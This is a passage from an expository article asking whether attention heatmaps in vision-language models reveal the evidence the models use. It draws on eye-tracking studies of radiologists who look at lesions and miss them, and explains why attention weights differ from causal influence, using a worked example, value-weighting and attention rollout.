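# Does where a vision-language model looks reveal what it uses to decide?

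## Attention maps, eye tracking and what it means to use evidence

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text, such as an answer to a question about a photograph. To do this, it computes attention weights, numbers that set how much it reads from each part of the input. The weights on the image can be drawn over it as a heatmap, usually called an attention map. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) notes that people widely read these maps as a record of where the model looks. Many also treat the bright areas as the evidence behind the answer, but researchers have long debated whether that is justified.

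*Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), an audit of medical VLMs, opens with a model that is asked whether a chest X-ray shows cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. The model says yes, the heatmap highlights the outline of the heart, and a reviewer concludes that the heart drove the answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan grant that the map "feels reassuring", but it shows only where certain weights were high. The reviewer's conclusion is about what the model would have answered if the heart had been a normal size, which nobody in this example has tested.

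### How a VLM takes in an image

*MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) describes in four steps how a vision-language model answers a question about an image. The software cuts the image into a grid of patches, and a vision encoder (a neural network for images) turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. A connecting network converts these vectors into a form that the language model accepts. The converted vectors are called image tokens, and each stands for one patch. They go into the language model ahead of the question, which is also split into tokens, roughly words or pieces of words. The language model then writes its answer one token at a time, computing each new token from everything before it.

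MedGemma-4B, a medical VLM from Google that Sadanandan and Behzadan audited, represents an X-ray with 256 image tokens in a 16 by 16 grid, so a small nodule can fit inside one square. Each token also carries information about other patches, because the encoder lets patches exchange information before the language model receives them. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues cite earlier work in which some tokens stored information about the whole image.

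The language model itself is a stack of layers (34 in MedGemma-4B), each with several attention heads that work in parallel. When a head processes a token, it gives that token and each earlier one an attention weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. Every token also has a value vector, which holds the content it passes on. The head multiplies each value vector by its token's weight and adds up the results. An attention map shows only the weights. In *Beyond Attention Maps*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain that the weights determine where the model reads and the values determine what it retrieves there.

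An answer token's attention may go mostly to the question and the instructions, with only a small part going to the image. The question's tokens come after the image tokens, so they already carry information from the image by the time the answer starts. An answer token can therefore get visual information indirectly through the question's tokens, and a map of its own attention to the image doesn't show this.

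### How an attention map is made

A single answer token has a separate set of attention weights for every head in every layer. An attention map combines these into one picture, and researchers have to choose how. Sadanandan and Behzadan take the last text token, average its weights on the 256 image tokens over all the heads in layers 10 to 20, and keep the top tenth, about 26 patches. To compare other versions of their maps with radiologists' outlines, they stretch the 16 by 16 grid to 224 by 224 pixels. Such stretching may be why a heatmap looks smooth and finely shaped on a screen, even when it is made from only 256 values.

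The fraction of image attention that falls on the evidence depends a good deal on which token's attention is measured. *Zoom Where the Answer Looks* (Hu, Xu and Hu, 2026) measured this fraction in Qwen3-VL, a family of open-weight VLMs, using 300 questions about documents, each with a box around the text that holds the answer. If attention were spread evenly over the image, 0.040 of it would fall inside the box. In the middle layers of the smallest model, the position just before the answer put 0.107 of its image attention inside the box, while the answer tokens put 0.167 there for the same images and questions. Across three model sizes, the fraction was 1.5 to 1.6 times higher for the answer tokens.

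The choice of layers also matters. Attention from the position just before the answer concentrates on the evidence about as well as attention from the answer tokens, but only in layers nearer the top. These are layers 17 to 20 of 28 in the smallest model and 28 to 31 of 36 in the largest. A map averaged over the middle layers will be vaguer than one taken from these layers.

Whether a higher-resolution image improves the attention map can depend on the measure used. Hu and colleagues gave the mid-sized model the correct answer and varied the number of image tokens. The fraction of attention inside the box hardly changed, from 0.28 with 98 tokens to 0.27 with 1,568. But a window drawn around the brightest area covered 54% of the evidence with 98 tokens and 83% with 1,568.

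Methods then scale the map in different ways. Zhang, Martin and colleagues average over all the tokens of the question and divide by the total attention that falls on the image, so that the patches add up to 1. This makes images comparable, but it hides how little attention the image as a whole may have received. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues divide the map for a question by the map that the same image yields for a generic instruction, "Write a general description of the image." This is meant to cancel visual attention sinks, which are image tokens that draw a large share of attention whatever the question. *WISH* (2026), a method for explaining single words of an answer, starts from attention gradients, which estimate how sensitive the output is to each attention weight, rather than from the weights themselves. It selects heads to suit the word, smooths out isolated bright spots and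 stretches the result so that the weakest point becomes 0 and the strongest 1. Such stretching gives a map a bright spot even when the underlying numbers are tiny or nearly equal.

Two careful analysts can therefore draw different maps for the same answer. A reviewer who sees only the finished heatmap cannot tell which choices went into it.

### What an eye tracker records

Talk of models "looking" comes from research on people. An eye tracker records where a person's eyes point. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) used one that took 60 readings a second to track radiologists' eyes. Only the fovea, the centre of the retina, gives sharp vision, so people shift their gaze about three times a second. A fixation is the brief pause on one spot between two shifts, and most detailed vision happens during fixations. Dwell time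 is the total time the eyes spend on a region.

Both measures depend on the researcher's settings. Software commonly separates fixations from jumps by how fast the gaze moves or how widely it scatters. Laborde, Roques and colleagues (2025) report in *Vision toolkit part 2. features and metrics for assessing oculomotor signal* that the field has no agreed thresholds, so different researchers can find different fixations in the same recording. Matsumoto and colleagues measured dwell time on a lesion by counting any gaze inside the lesion's box or within 50 pixels of it. They added this margin, about 1.1 degrees of visual angle, to allow for the width of foveal vision.

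People can also attend to something without moving their eyes. *No Advantage for Separating Overt and Covert Attention in Visual Search* describes an experiment in which Hermann von Helmholtz kept his gaze on a pinhole in a darkened room and found that he could still attend to a region away from it. Wu and Wolfe point out in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (2019) that this covert attention moves faster than the eyes and may reach a tumour before the first eye movement begins. Gaze is therefore an indirect measure of human attention. An attention weight is more direct, because it is the exact number used in the model's computation. Neither shows what happens to the information afterwards, and human experts sometimes look directly at a lesion and fail to report it.

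### What counts as using evidence

A model causally uses a piece of evidence if changing that evidence, with the rest held fixed, would change its answer or the probability of that answer. This definition compares two runs of the model, but a heatmap comes from only one.

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a procedure in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*. They took questions that a model had answered correctly about a finding inside a box drawn by an expert. They then used an image-editing model to remove the finding from the boxed region, and kept the case only if the answer changed. Next they edited the image outside the box and required the answer to stay the same, which screens out models that change their answer after any edit.

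Requiring the answer to flip is a demanding standard, and Sadanandan and Behzadan use a finer one. They cover the patches with flat grey one at a time, which takes 256 runs per image, and record how far the model's margin in favour of its answer falls each time. A patch that lowers the margin without reversing the answer still counts as evidence used under the definition above, though perhaps it didn't matter much.

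The methods described so far all change the content of the image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) swapped in another patient's radiograph, blacked out the region that a radiologist had marked, and, as a control, blacked out an area of the same size elsewhere. The control is needed because a black rectangle is itself new content, and a model may react to the rectangle rather than to the loss of the finding.

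Attention knockout, which Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) use in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, blocks the attention path and leaves the image unchanged. The researchers set the attention weights from chosen tokens to the image tokens to zero, and the remaining weights are rescaled. This does not undo earlier computation, so if the question's tokens already carry information about the finding, the model can still use it to give the same answer. Osaka and colleagues therefore warn that if a knockout does not reduce accuracy, this does not show that the image information is absent or unused. Painting the finding out of the image removes it from every route at once, so an unchanged answer after that edit is much stronger evidence that the model did not use the finding.

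Researchers also need to separate necessity from sufficiency. Evidence is necessary if the answer changes without it, and sufficient if it can support the answer without the rest of the image. The deletion and insertion tests that Sadanandan and Behzadan ran on their maps follow this division. Deletion removes parts of the image, starting with those brightest on the map, and tracks how quickly the answer loses support. Insertion starts from an image without content and restores the parts in the same order.

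The two can differ when an image contains the same evidence twice. Lotfinia and colleagues had 452 cases with a marked region. In 176 of them, the finding had two or more boxes on the same radiograph, and the mask covered only one. A model that keeps its answer in such a case may be relying on a box still in view. On a strict reading of the definition, it uses the boxes together but neither one alone, which sounds odd but is accurate. Masking one region at a time will miss this kind of use.

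### Four claims behind a heatmap

The reviewer with the chest X-ray might draw any of four conclusions from the heatmap, and they need different evidence.

1. Location: the map lands on the evidence region, the part of the image that people have marked as containing what the question requires.
2. Influence: the content under the bright area caused the answer.
3. Correctness: a map focused on a sensible place means that the answer is right.
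4. Resemblance: a map that looks like an expert's gaze means that the model uses the image as the expert does.

Location is the easiest to check because it takes only a map and a box. The check must allow for chance, since a large box will catch a good deal of attention however the attention is spread. But the box reflects human judgment, and Xiong and colleagues caution that a model may reach a correct answer through spurious cues outside it. In that case, a map that misses the box could accurately show what the model used.

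Influence is a matter of faithfulness, which is how well an explanation shows what caused the output, rather than what looks plausible to a person. Only an intervention can establish it directly. Sadanandan and Behzadan consider a heatmap faithful only if the model uses the image and its attention falls on the regions whose removal changes the answer.

Gaze is linked to accuracy in human readers, so we might expect a model's attention maps to be linked to whether its answers are correct. *A systematic review of eye-tracking technology in electrocardiogram interpretation research* covers at least eight studies that link gaze to diagnostic accuracy, including one in which accuracy rose with dwell time on the abnormal part of the trace. Testing for such a link in models means checking whether their maps differ between right and wrong answers. Treating a map's resemblance to human gaze as evidence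 of what the model uses requires the largest inference. Even a perfect match would show only that the model and the person directed their attention to the same places, not what either did with the information.

LLaVA-Med-7B, one of the eight systems that Lotfinia and colleagues audited, shows how an attention map could highlight the right region even when that region doesn't determine the answer. The model answered Yes to all 2,513 questions for which it gave a usable answer. None of its correct answers changed when the researchers covered the marked region or replaced the radiograph with one from a patient without the finding. The model still computes attention weights for each X-ray, and a map of those weights could peak inside the radiologist's box. If the finding were present, the answer would also be right, so a reviewer would see nothing wrong, even though the model would have given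 the same answer about a healthy chest. The finding may still have slightly changed the probability of a Yes, which a count of flipped answers can miss.

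## Eye-tracking studies of experts who look at a target and miss it

Radiologists miss many abnormalities that are plainly visible once somebody points to them. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, estimate that perhaps 70% of the lesions missed on mammograms are visible in this way. Researchers have used eye trackers to study these misses since the 1970s, and they have found that radiologists looked at many of the lesions they missed, which means that people can look at evidence without using it.

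### Search, recognition and decision errors

In 1978, Kundel, Nodine and Carmody published the study that much of this work builds on. They tracked clinicians' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules, small round growths that can be an early sign of cancer, and sorted the missed nodules into three types of error. In a search error, the clinician never looked directly at the nodule. In a recognition error, the clinician looked at it briefly and moved on. In a decision error, the clinician looked at it for longer or kept returning to it, but still didn't report it. Wu and Wolfe give the split as about 30% search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors, which means the clinicians had looked directly at about 70% of the nodules they missed.

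This study had only two readers, according to *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* (Van De Luecht and Reed, 2021), which reviewed 25 eye-tracking studies of lung nodules. With so few readers, the percentages could easily have come out differently, but Wu and Wolfe report similar proportions in a variety of other studies.

Dwell time separates recognition errors from decision errors. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) describes a cut-off of 600 milliseconds for a gaze within 2.8 degrees of the nodule. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* (Williams and Drew, 2019) puts the cut-off at one second. Under either cut-off, a shorter gaze is supposed to mean a recognition error, where the reader failed to pick the nodule out from its background, and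 a longer gaze is supposed to mean a decision error, where the reader noticed something, examined it and wrongly dismissed it.

This assumes that the time a reader spends looking at a spot measures how far they got in thinking about it, and that one cut-off suits everyone. Both assumptions are doubtful. Experts spend less time on nodules than trainees, so more of their misses count as recognition errors, as Williams and Drew note. But those misses may be wrong decisions that the experts reached faster.

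Cain, Adamo and Mitroff instead derived the cut-off from eye movements recorded over thousands of trials of a search task with several targets. Their cut-off was about a quarter of the usual value. They also found little sign of two distinct kinds of error. Their data better fit a model in which evidence builds up during a fixation until it reaches a threshold. On that account, recognition and decision errors lie on one continuous scale, and the 25% and 45% in the 1978 study depend on the chosen cut-off. The combined 70% would be the same with any cut-off, though it does depend on how close the gaze must come to a nodule to count as a look.

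The mix of errors also changes with the type of scan. A chest CT can be a stack of a thousand cross-sections that the reader scrolls through. Ribs no longer lie on top of a nodule, but there is far more to search. Drew and colleagues found relatively few decision errors when radiologists searched lung CT scans. They also distinguished "drillers", who keep their eyes on one area while scrolling quickly through the depth of the lung, from "scanners", who look widely across each slice while scrolling slowly. Van De Luecht and Reed give search errors as 60% for scanners and 30% for drillers.

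In a virtual flight through the colon, built from CT images, readers made almost no search errors, and most of their misses were recognition errors. In breast tomosynthesis, which produces a stack of X-ray slices, misses of microcalcifications (tiny calcium deposits) were split evenly between search and recognition errors, while misses of masses were mainly recognition errors. Williams and Drew think an abnormality may be easier to identify, once the eyes reach it, in images without overlapping structures. They also doubt whether the old cut-offs suit images that people scroll through, so some of the shift may come from the method.

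Readers are also less likely to report an abnormality when they have already found another. When Berbaum and colleagues tracked readers' eyes on chest X-rays, they found that very few of these misses were search errors, although researchers had first assumed that readers stopped searching too soon. About 35% were recognition errors and 58% were decision errors. Brunyé and colleagues describe later work in which finding one lung nodule did not impair the detection of others but did change readers' willingness to report them. Two readers could therefore look at a nodule in the same way but only one might report it, because they apply different standards.

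### The gorilla in the lung scan

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice a fully visible but unexpected object while concentrating on something else. In the best-known demonstration, people counted basketball passes in a video, and about half did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene.

In *The invisible gorilla strikes again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search five lung CT scans for nodules, with about three minutes for each scan. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule and spread over five slices. Twenty of the radiologists missed it. More than half of those 20 had looked directly at it, according to *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024). Wu and Wolfe add that the radiologists who missed it spent nearly six seconds on average on the slices that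 contained the gorilla and fixated the gorilla itself for about a third of a second. All 25 people in a separate group without medical training missed it.

The gorilla was easy to see in control conditions, so poor visibility doesn't explain why the radiologists missed it. Wu and Wolfe think the radiologists had tuned their attention to small, round, white things, whose colour and shape differ from the gorilla's. Most of the misses look like recognition errors under Kundel's scheme.

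Radiologists have objected to the gorilla study because gorillas do not occur in lungs. Williams and colleagues later ran a study with abnormalities that patients actually have. Fifty radiologists searched seven chest CT scans for lung nodules, and the final scan also contained a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three of the 50 failed to report the mass, and 15 failed to report the lymph nodes. Hults and colleagues point out that the mass was outside the chest wall, while the radiologists were searching inside it, so some may never have looked at the mass. The experiment therefore supports the gorilla study's finding that radiologists miss things they are not searching for, but it is weaker evidence that people look straight at something and miss it.

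Expertise offers little protection against inattentional blindness. *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) combined 14 samples with 1,153 participants, including radiologists, police officers, basketball players and anaesthetists. Among experts, 56% missed the unexpected object, compared with 62% of novices. The odds of noticing it were 1.33 times as high for experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.78 to 2.28, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest disadvantage to a sizeable advantage. Whether the object was related to the experts' field made no notable difference.

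In one study, the experts did worse than novices. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, gave 40 fingerprint analysts and 40 novices six pairs of prints to compare and hid a gorilla in the last pair. For half of each group, the gorilla was small and near the edge of a print. Six of 20 analysts and four of 20 novices noticed it, which is not a reliable difference. For the others, it was a silhouette that covered nearly the whole print and looked like thickened ridges. Nine of 20 novices noticed the silhouette, but only two of 20 analysts did, even though they spent about twice as long on the pair as the novices.

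Robson and Tangen didn't report eye movements, but an analyst could hardly compare the ridges without looking at some part of a gorilla that filled the print. The analysts also got 93% of their comparisons right, against 69% for the novices. Robson and Tangen conclude that training had taught the analysts to disregard differences in pressure and ink, which were what made up the gorilla. If only people who mentioned the gorilla during the comparison count as having noticed it, the two groups' noticing rates no longer differ significantly.

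Researchers call these cases "looked but failed to see" errors, but the name may be inaccurate for some of them. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023), in *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)*, point out that a person may see something and forget it, or see it and lack the confidence to mention it. In their experiments, people who said they had noticed nothing unusual still did better than chance when asked whether the object had been on the left or right, or whether it was red or blue. Some "missed" objects are therefore seen but not reported, and the gaze record would look the same whether or not the person saw the object.

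The same person looking at the same picture may miss a target once and find it the next time. Li and colleagues had people search for a letter T among Ls and showed them each display twice, mixed in with hundreds of others. Suppose someone misses 10% of the targets each time. If the misses are random, the person should miss about 1% of the targets both times (0.1 × 0.1). If certain displays cause the misses, the figure could be as high as 10%. The results almost matched the prediction for random misses. Medical images are harder than letters on a plain background, and readers may miss some lesions every time. But the experiment shows that people can miss a clear target for reasons unrelated to the image.

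### Detecting a target without looking straight at it

People can also detect things they have not fixated. The useful field of view is the area around the point of gaze within which a person can do a given task. It shrinks when the target is small, faint or surrounded by clutter. Kundel and colleagues found that a radius of 3.5 degrees was the most effective for detecting faint lung nodules. In another experiment, observers saw chest X-rays for 300 milliseconds, about the length of one fixation, and detected half as many nodules when these lay 5 degrees from the point of gaze. Van De Luecht and Reed put the limit at 5 degrees for X-rays and 2.7 degrees for CT. Wu and Wolfe report that in a CT study by Ebner, Tall and colleagues (2017), *Variations in the functional visual field for detection of lung nodules*, detection depended on the size of the nodule and the complexity of the surrounding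 lung as well as on distance from the point of gaze.

Any statement that a reader "looked at" part of an image assumes something about how much the reader can take in around the point of gaze. In *Characterizing search, recognition, and decision in the detection of lung nodules*, Rubin and colleagues (2015) counted everything within 50 pixels of the gaze, or about 3 centimetres, as searched. Their 13 radiologists read 40 lung CT scans with 157 artificial nodules added. By this measure, the radiologists searched an average of 26.7% of the lung tissue. Yet the searched region contained between 86 and 143 of the nodules, depending on the reader, or 75% overall according to Wu and Wolfe.

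Rubin and colleagues placed nodules at random in the lung, yet the quarter of the lung that radiologists looked at contained three quarters of the nodules. An unguided gaze would have covered about a quarter of them. Wu and Wolfe cite the result as an example of experts learning where they don't need to look, but knowing where nodules usually grow would have helped little when the placement was random. It seems more likely that the radiologists picked up a hint of a nodule away from the centre of gaze and then moved their eyes towards it, as covert attention would allow.

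These figures describe coverage and do not show that radiologists detect nodules far from where they are looking. In 990 of 992 correct detections, the reader's gaze had come within 50 pixels of the nodule. Readers still missed many nodules inside the region they searched. The least sensitive reader detected 47 of 100 such nodules, and the most sensitive detected 103 of 124. Rubin said in AuntMinnie's *Gaze tracking uncovers nodule detection patterns* that readers varied remarkably in how well they detected nodules with peripheral vision and in how often they missed those at the centre of their gaze.

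Radiologists can sometimes detect an abnormality without being able to locate it. Evans and colleagues showed radiologists mammograms for as little as a quarter of a second, which is too short for a deliberate eye movement, and asked whether each was abnormal. The radiologists did better than chance, but when asked to mark the most suspicious spot on an outline of the breast, they did no better than guessing. They could even tell normal from abnormal when they saw only a cancer patient's opposite breast, which had no visible lesion. They were apparently responding to something in the texture of the tissue, and no fixation could show which spot they had relied on.

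Readers can't fill these gaps by remembering where they looked. Võ, Aizenman and Wolfe showed people a scene for three seconds and then, on a quarter of the trials, asked them to click on 12 places they had fixated. Their answers beat chance but were no better than their guesses about where somebody else would have looked. In a follow-up, Kok and colleagues highlighted the point of gaze during the search, and people's memory of where they had looked barely improved. So a radiologist who sincerely reports having checked a region may be describing what a sensible reader would have done.

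### What gaze can reveal

A long dwell time on a place that the reader doesn't report is still a warning sign of a missed nodule. Van De Luecht and Reed describe a study in which readers had spent more than a second on 65% of the nodules they missed. Readers spent an average of 3.1 seconds on the missed nodules that they had fixated. They pass over normal tissue much faster, and make between half and four fifths of their correct decisions to report nothing within the first second of fixation.

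*Non-Conscious Detection of "Missed" Lung Nodules by Radiologists* (DiGirolamo, Sorcini and colleagues, 2025) compared the nodules that people missed with matching patches of normal tissue. Six radiologists and six people without medical training viewed 18 chest CT scans, according to *Using Eye Tracking to Understand Non-Conscious Detection of Small Lung Nodules*, a case study by SR Research, which makes the eye tracker. Half of the scans were abnormal and contained 16 nodules in total. The radiologists looked longer, and with wider pupils, at the nodules they missed than at normal tissue. The untrained viewers showed no reliable difference, averaging 197 milliseconds on missed nodules and 180 on normal tissue.

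DiGirolamo and colleagues conclude that the radiologists had detected the nodules without being conscious of them. The contrast with the untrained group suggests that training contributed, though six people per group is very few. It is less clear that the detection was unconscious, because a radiologist who had a faint, conscious suspicion and decided not to report it might also look longer. Nartker and colleagues have found that people are often too cautious in reporting what they saw.

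The best evidence that dwell time is useful comes from showing readers where their eyes dwelled. Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski (1990) tracked readers' eyes as they searched chest X-rays, then showed them the image again with a circle around each place where their eyes had rested for more than a second in total. Performance improved by 16%, and the readers found more real nodules without raising more false alarms. A second look without circles brought no improvement. However, the experiment had only three readers, and Wu and Wolfe warn that telling people where they have fixated may be less useful in other contexts.

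A circled area may not contain a nodule. According to Van De Luecht and Reed, readers looked longest at false positives, places they wrongly reported as nodules. Dwell time can also rise without any gain in accuracy, as it did for readers who expected many abnormal images.

More recent work examines finer eye movements and readers who use AI. In *Microsaccade Dynamics Enhance Nodule Detection and Discriminate Reader Expertise Levels*, Alexander, Waite and colleagues (2026) had 26 people, from untrained observers to senior radiologists, search 148 chest radiographs. They link microsaccades, the tiny movements the eye makes during a fixation, to both nodule detection and expertise. If they are right, two fixations of equal length can differ in how useful they are, which dwell time doesn't measure. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) announced a study in which AI support helped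 radiologists detect breast cancer more accurately and devote more attention to suspicious areas. The change in where they looked may have improved their accuracy, but the AI's advice itself may also have done so.

### From eyes to attention heads

The human studies show that people can look at a target without detecting it, and can detect an abnormality without locating it. Radiologists have looked at nodules, and at an image of a gorilla, without reporting them, and have recognised abnormal mammograms without finding a lesion. Just as a fixation doesn't establish that a person detected a nodule, an attention map that peaks on a nodule doesn't establish that a vision-language model did. The mammogram experiments also point to a problem with heatmaps. If a model relies on the texture of a whole image, its evidence has no single location, but the heatmap will still have a brightest spot.

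The human studies show that where people look can differ from what they use to decide, but they don't show that models make the same errors. Unfixated parts of an image may reach a person's brain only as a blur, but a VLM has no fovea. Its encoder processes every patch at the same resolution, and information about a patch enters the language model even if the attention map shows little attention there. Kundel's search error therefore has no exact counterpart in a VLM. The closest case is a system that crops and enlarges part of an image before it answers, because the enlarged view lacks whatever fell outside the crop.

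A person's eyes also rest on one place at a time, while a model's many heads can attend to different places at once. An attention map averaged over the heads resembles a gaze map, but it may not match any single head's map. This matters for comparisons between model maps and human fixations, and for systems such as GazeX, a model trained on radiologists' eye movements and described in *Seeing through experts' eyes*. A model that matched a radiologist's gaze perfectly would also attend to the nodules that the radiologist looked at and missed.

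An attention weight also differs from dwell time. A radiologist who stares at a spot for three seconds has had longer to examine it, and the long look can signal doubt. An attention head spends no more time computing a large weight than a small one. Circling the places where radiologists had lingered helped because they could look again and change their minds. There is no reason to assume that a bright patch on an attention map marks a finding that the model nearly reported.

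## Why an attention weight does not measure influence

An attention weight sets how much of a token's value vector a head copies. The token's effect on the answer also depends on what that vector contains and how the rest of the model uses it. A token with a small weight can therefore decide the answer while tokens with much larger weights have almost no influence.

### The attention formula

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer, the type of network that VLMs use as their language model. It gives this formula for attention:

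Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Each token enters a head as a vector. The head multiplies this vector by each of three learned matrices to get three vectors, called the query, key and value. Q, K and V in the formula are the stacked queries, keys and values of all the tokens.

To update a token, the head compares that token's query with the key of every token it can read from. It multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, so a better match gets a higher score. Vectors with more entries tend to give larger scores, so the head divides each score by √dₖ, where dₖ is the number of entries in a key. The softmax then raises e to the power of each scaled score and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. A token whose scaled score is 1.1 higher than another's gets about three times the weight. Multiplying the weights by V then gives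 the weighted sum of the value vectors.

Attention weights are computed without the value vectors, so a large weight can fall on a value vector that is close to zero. A head's weights must also sum to 1 even when no token is a good match, and *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the surplus weight often goes to tokens that carry little information.

### A worked example

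Suppose a head reads from three image tokens, each with a single number as its value, and a positive output pushes the model towards answering Yes. The last two columns give the head's output after the token in that row is deleted.

| Token | Weight | Value | Contribution | Output if the other two share its weight | Output if its weight goes to a token with value zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
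| B | 0.15 | 2 | 0.30 | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| C | 0.05 | −4 | −0.20 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

With all three tokens in place, the output is the sum of their contributions, 0.108. A contributes least, though an attention map would show it as the bright spot and C as barely visible. C has a sixteenth of A's weight but contributes 25 times as much, in the opposite direction to the other two. The map can't show that direction because weights are never negative.

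Deleting A does not settle how much it matters, because the result depends on where its weight goes. If B and C share it in proportion to their existing weights, their weights rise to 0.75 and 0.25, the output rises from 0.108 to 0.50, and A looks like the most influential of the three tokens. If the weight goes instead to a text token whose value is zero, the output barely changes, to 0.10, and A looks like the least influential.

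Both results are correct. A's content hardly matters, but its large weight reduces the weights of B and C, and deletion with sharing measures both effects together. Osaka and colleagues' attention knockout shares the deleted item's weight among the rest. Serrano and Smith (2019) did the same with text models in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, to avoid shrinking the layer's output towards zero in a way the model never encountered in training.

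Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *VisiPruner*, found the same difference in a real VLM. When they stopped the text tokens from attending to any of the 576 image tokens in the first two layers of LLaVA-v1.5 7B, its score on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, fell from 61.95 to 57.41. When they moved all that attention to one randomly chosen image token, the score was 61.98. A single random token can supply very little of the picture, so the drop from blocking must have come from disturbing the weights rather than from missing content. The model did need the content in the middle layers, where moving the attention to one token lowered the score to 49.42, lower than blocking it did (51.73).

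### Effects outside the head

The example covers one head in one layer. By the time a later layer reads a token, that token may hold information from many others. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) studied a six-layer text model that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. In the first layer, attention ranked the words in much the same order as this test, with a correlation of 0.69. In layers two to four, the correlation was between −0.11 and 0.10.

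Image tokens have the same problem. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked ten VLMs to name the main object in a photograph. In the LLaVA models, only some of the tokens on the object contributed to the answer, along with a few background tokens. One explanation they offer is that the vision encoder stores information about the whole image in tokens away from the object. *Where To Look?* (2026) reports a similar result from causal tracing, which corrupts the input, restores one internal state from the clean run and measures how much of the original output returns. Some tokens strongly affected the output but were not consistently on the object the question was about.

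Image content can also reach the answer indirectly, through the question's tokens. In Kim and colleagues' naming task, however, it moved directly to the last few tokens before the answer, without passing through the question.

Later processing can change what attention brings in. The model adds each head's output to the token's existing vector, and a feed-forward network then transforms the sum for each token separately. If one head adds 0.108 and a later layer adds −0.108, the head's contribution never reaches the answer. A later layer could instead multiply the contribution by ten, and the attention weight would be the same in either case.

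Influence is hard to detect by deleting one part at a time when an X-ray shows the same finding twice or several heads do the same job. When Kim and colleagues disabled the heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B one at a time, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the effect on the answer's score in 80% of cases. They suspected that other heads were making up for the missing one, so they disabled many different groups of heads and fitted a linear model to predict the score based on which heads were still on. On average, the linear model explained more than 77% of the variation in each of the ten VLMs.

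It also measured each head's contribution, which had no significant correlation with how much attention the head gave the image. In the LLaVA models, heads in the early layers attended heavily to the image but contributed little. An attention map that averages over heads can therefore hide the few that matter. For example, one of ten heads might supply the answer and put 0.90 of its attention on a lung nodule, while the other nine each put 0.50 on an empty corner and none on the nodule. The averaged map would then show 0.45 for the corner and 0.09 for the nodule.

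Attention was more informative about individual image tokens. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the correlation between a token's weight on a weighted attention map and its measured contribution was 0.70, although many tokens with large weights contributed little. The models only had to name the main object, which is one of the easiest tasks for a VLM, and Kim and colleagues used only images that the models got right, so this figure may not hold for harder questions.

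### Value-weighting and rollout

To fix the problem in the worked example, *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposes multiplying each token's weight by its transformed value vector and measuring the length of the result. This gives 0.008 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.20 for C, so A falls to last place.

The change made a large difference in BERT, an older text model. Its heads gave very large weights to punctuation and to the markers that separate passages, so other researchers had reported that BERT attended to them heavily. Kobayashi and colleagues found that these tokens contributed little, because their value vectors tended to be short where their weights were large. BERT also discounted common words almost entirely through their values rather than their weights. Across the vocabulary, a word's rarity correlated at 0.75 with the length of its transformed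 value vector and at 0.06 with its attention weight.

Value-weighting also has limits. It measures a length, which has no sign, so B and C both count as large even though they partly cancel out. The method stops at the output of attention, so it misses what later layers do, and it doesn't establish which patches a token's content originally came from.

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced, addresses this mixing of tokens. It averages the heads in each layer and then assumes that half of each token's new content comes from attention and half from what the token already held:

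A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Here W is the table of averaged attention weights, and I, the identity matrix, represents each token keeping its own content. Rollout multiplies these tables across layers. Suppose a question token gives an image token a weight of 0.4 in one layer, and the answer token gives that question token a weight of 0.6 in the next. Halving these gives 0.2 and 0.3, so the path from image to answer has a weight of 0.06. Rollout adds up all such paths, so it can assign weight to a patch that the answer token never attended to directly.

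In the verb model, rollout raised the final layer's correlation with the blanking test from 0.29 to 0.71. It raised the correlation with gradients only from 0.09 to 0.13 in a compact version of BERT that classified film reviews.

Rollout ignores the values, so it would still rank a token like A highest. It also leaves out the feed-forward networks and assumes the half-and-half split instead of measuring it for the model at hand. Averaging the heads brings back the problem of the nodule and the corner, though *GMAR* (2025) uses gradients to weight some heads more than others. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) adds that rollout produces the same map whichever answer the model favours. Rollout therefore can't separate the evidence for cardiomegaly from the evidence against it.

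In models that generate text, tokens can attend only to earlier tokens, so more of the paths lead to tokens near the start. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout will favour these early tokens unless it is corrected. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a generative model that took images and found large artefacts at the last two image patches. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses words such as "influence" only for what rollout calculates, not for how the model's internal states actually change, a distinction that also applies when reading a rollout heatmap.

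### "Attention is not explanation"

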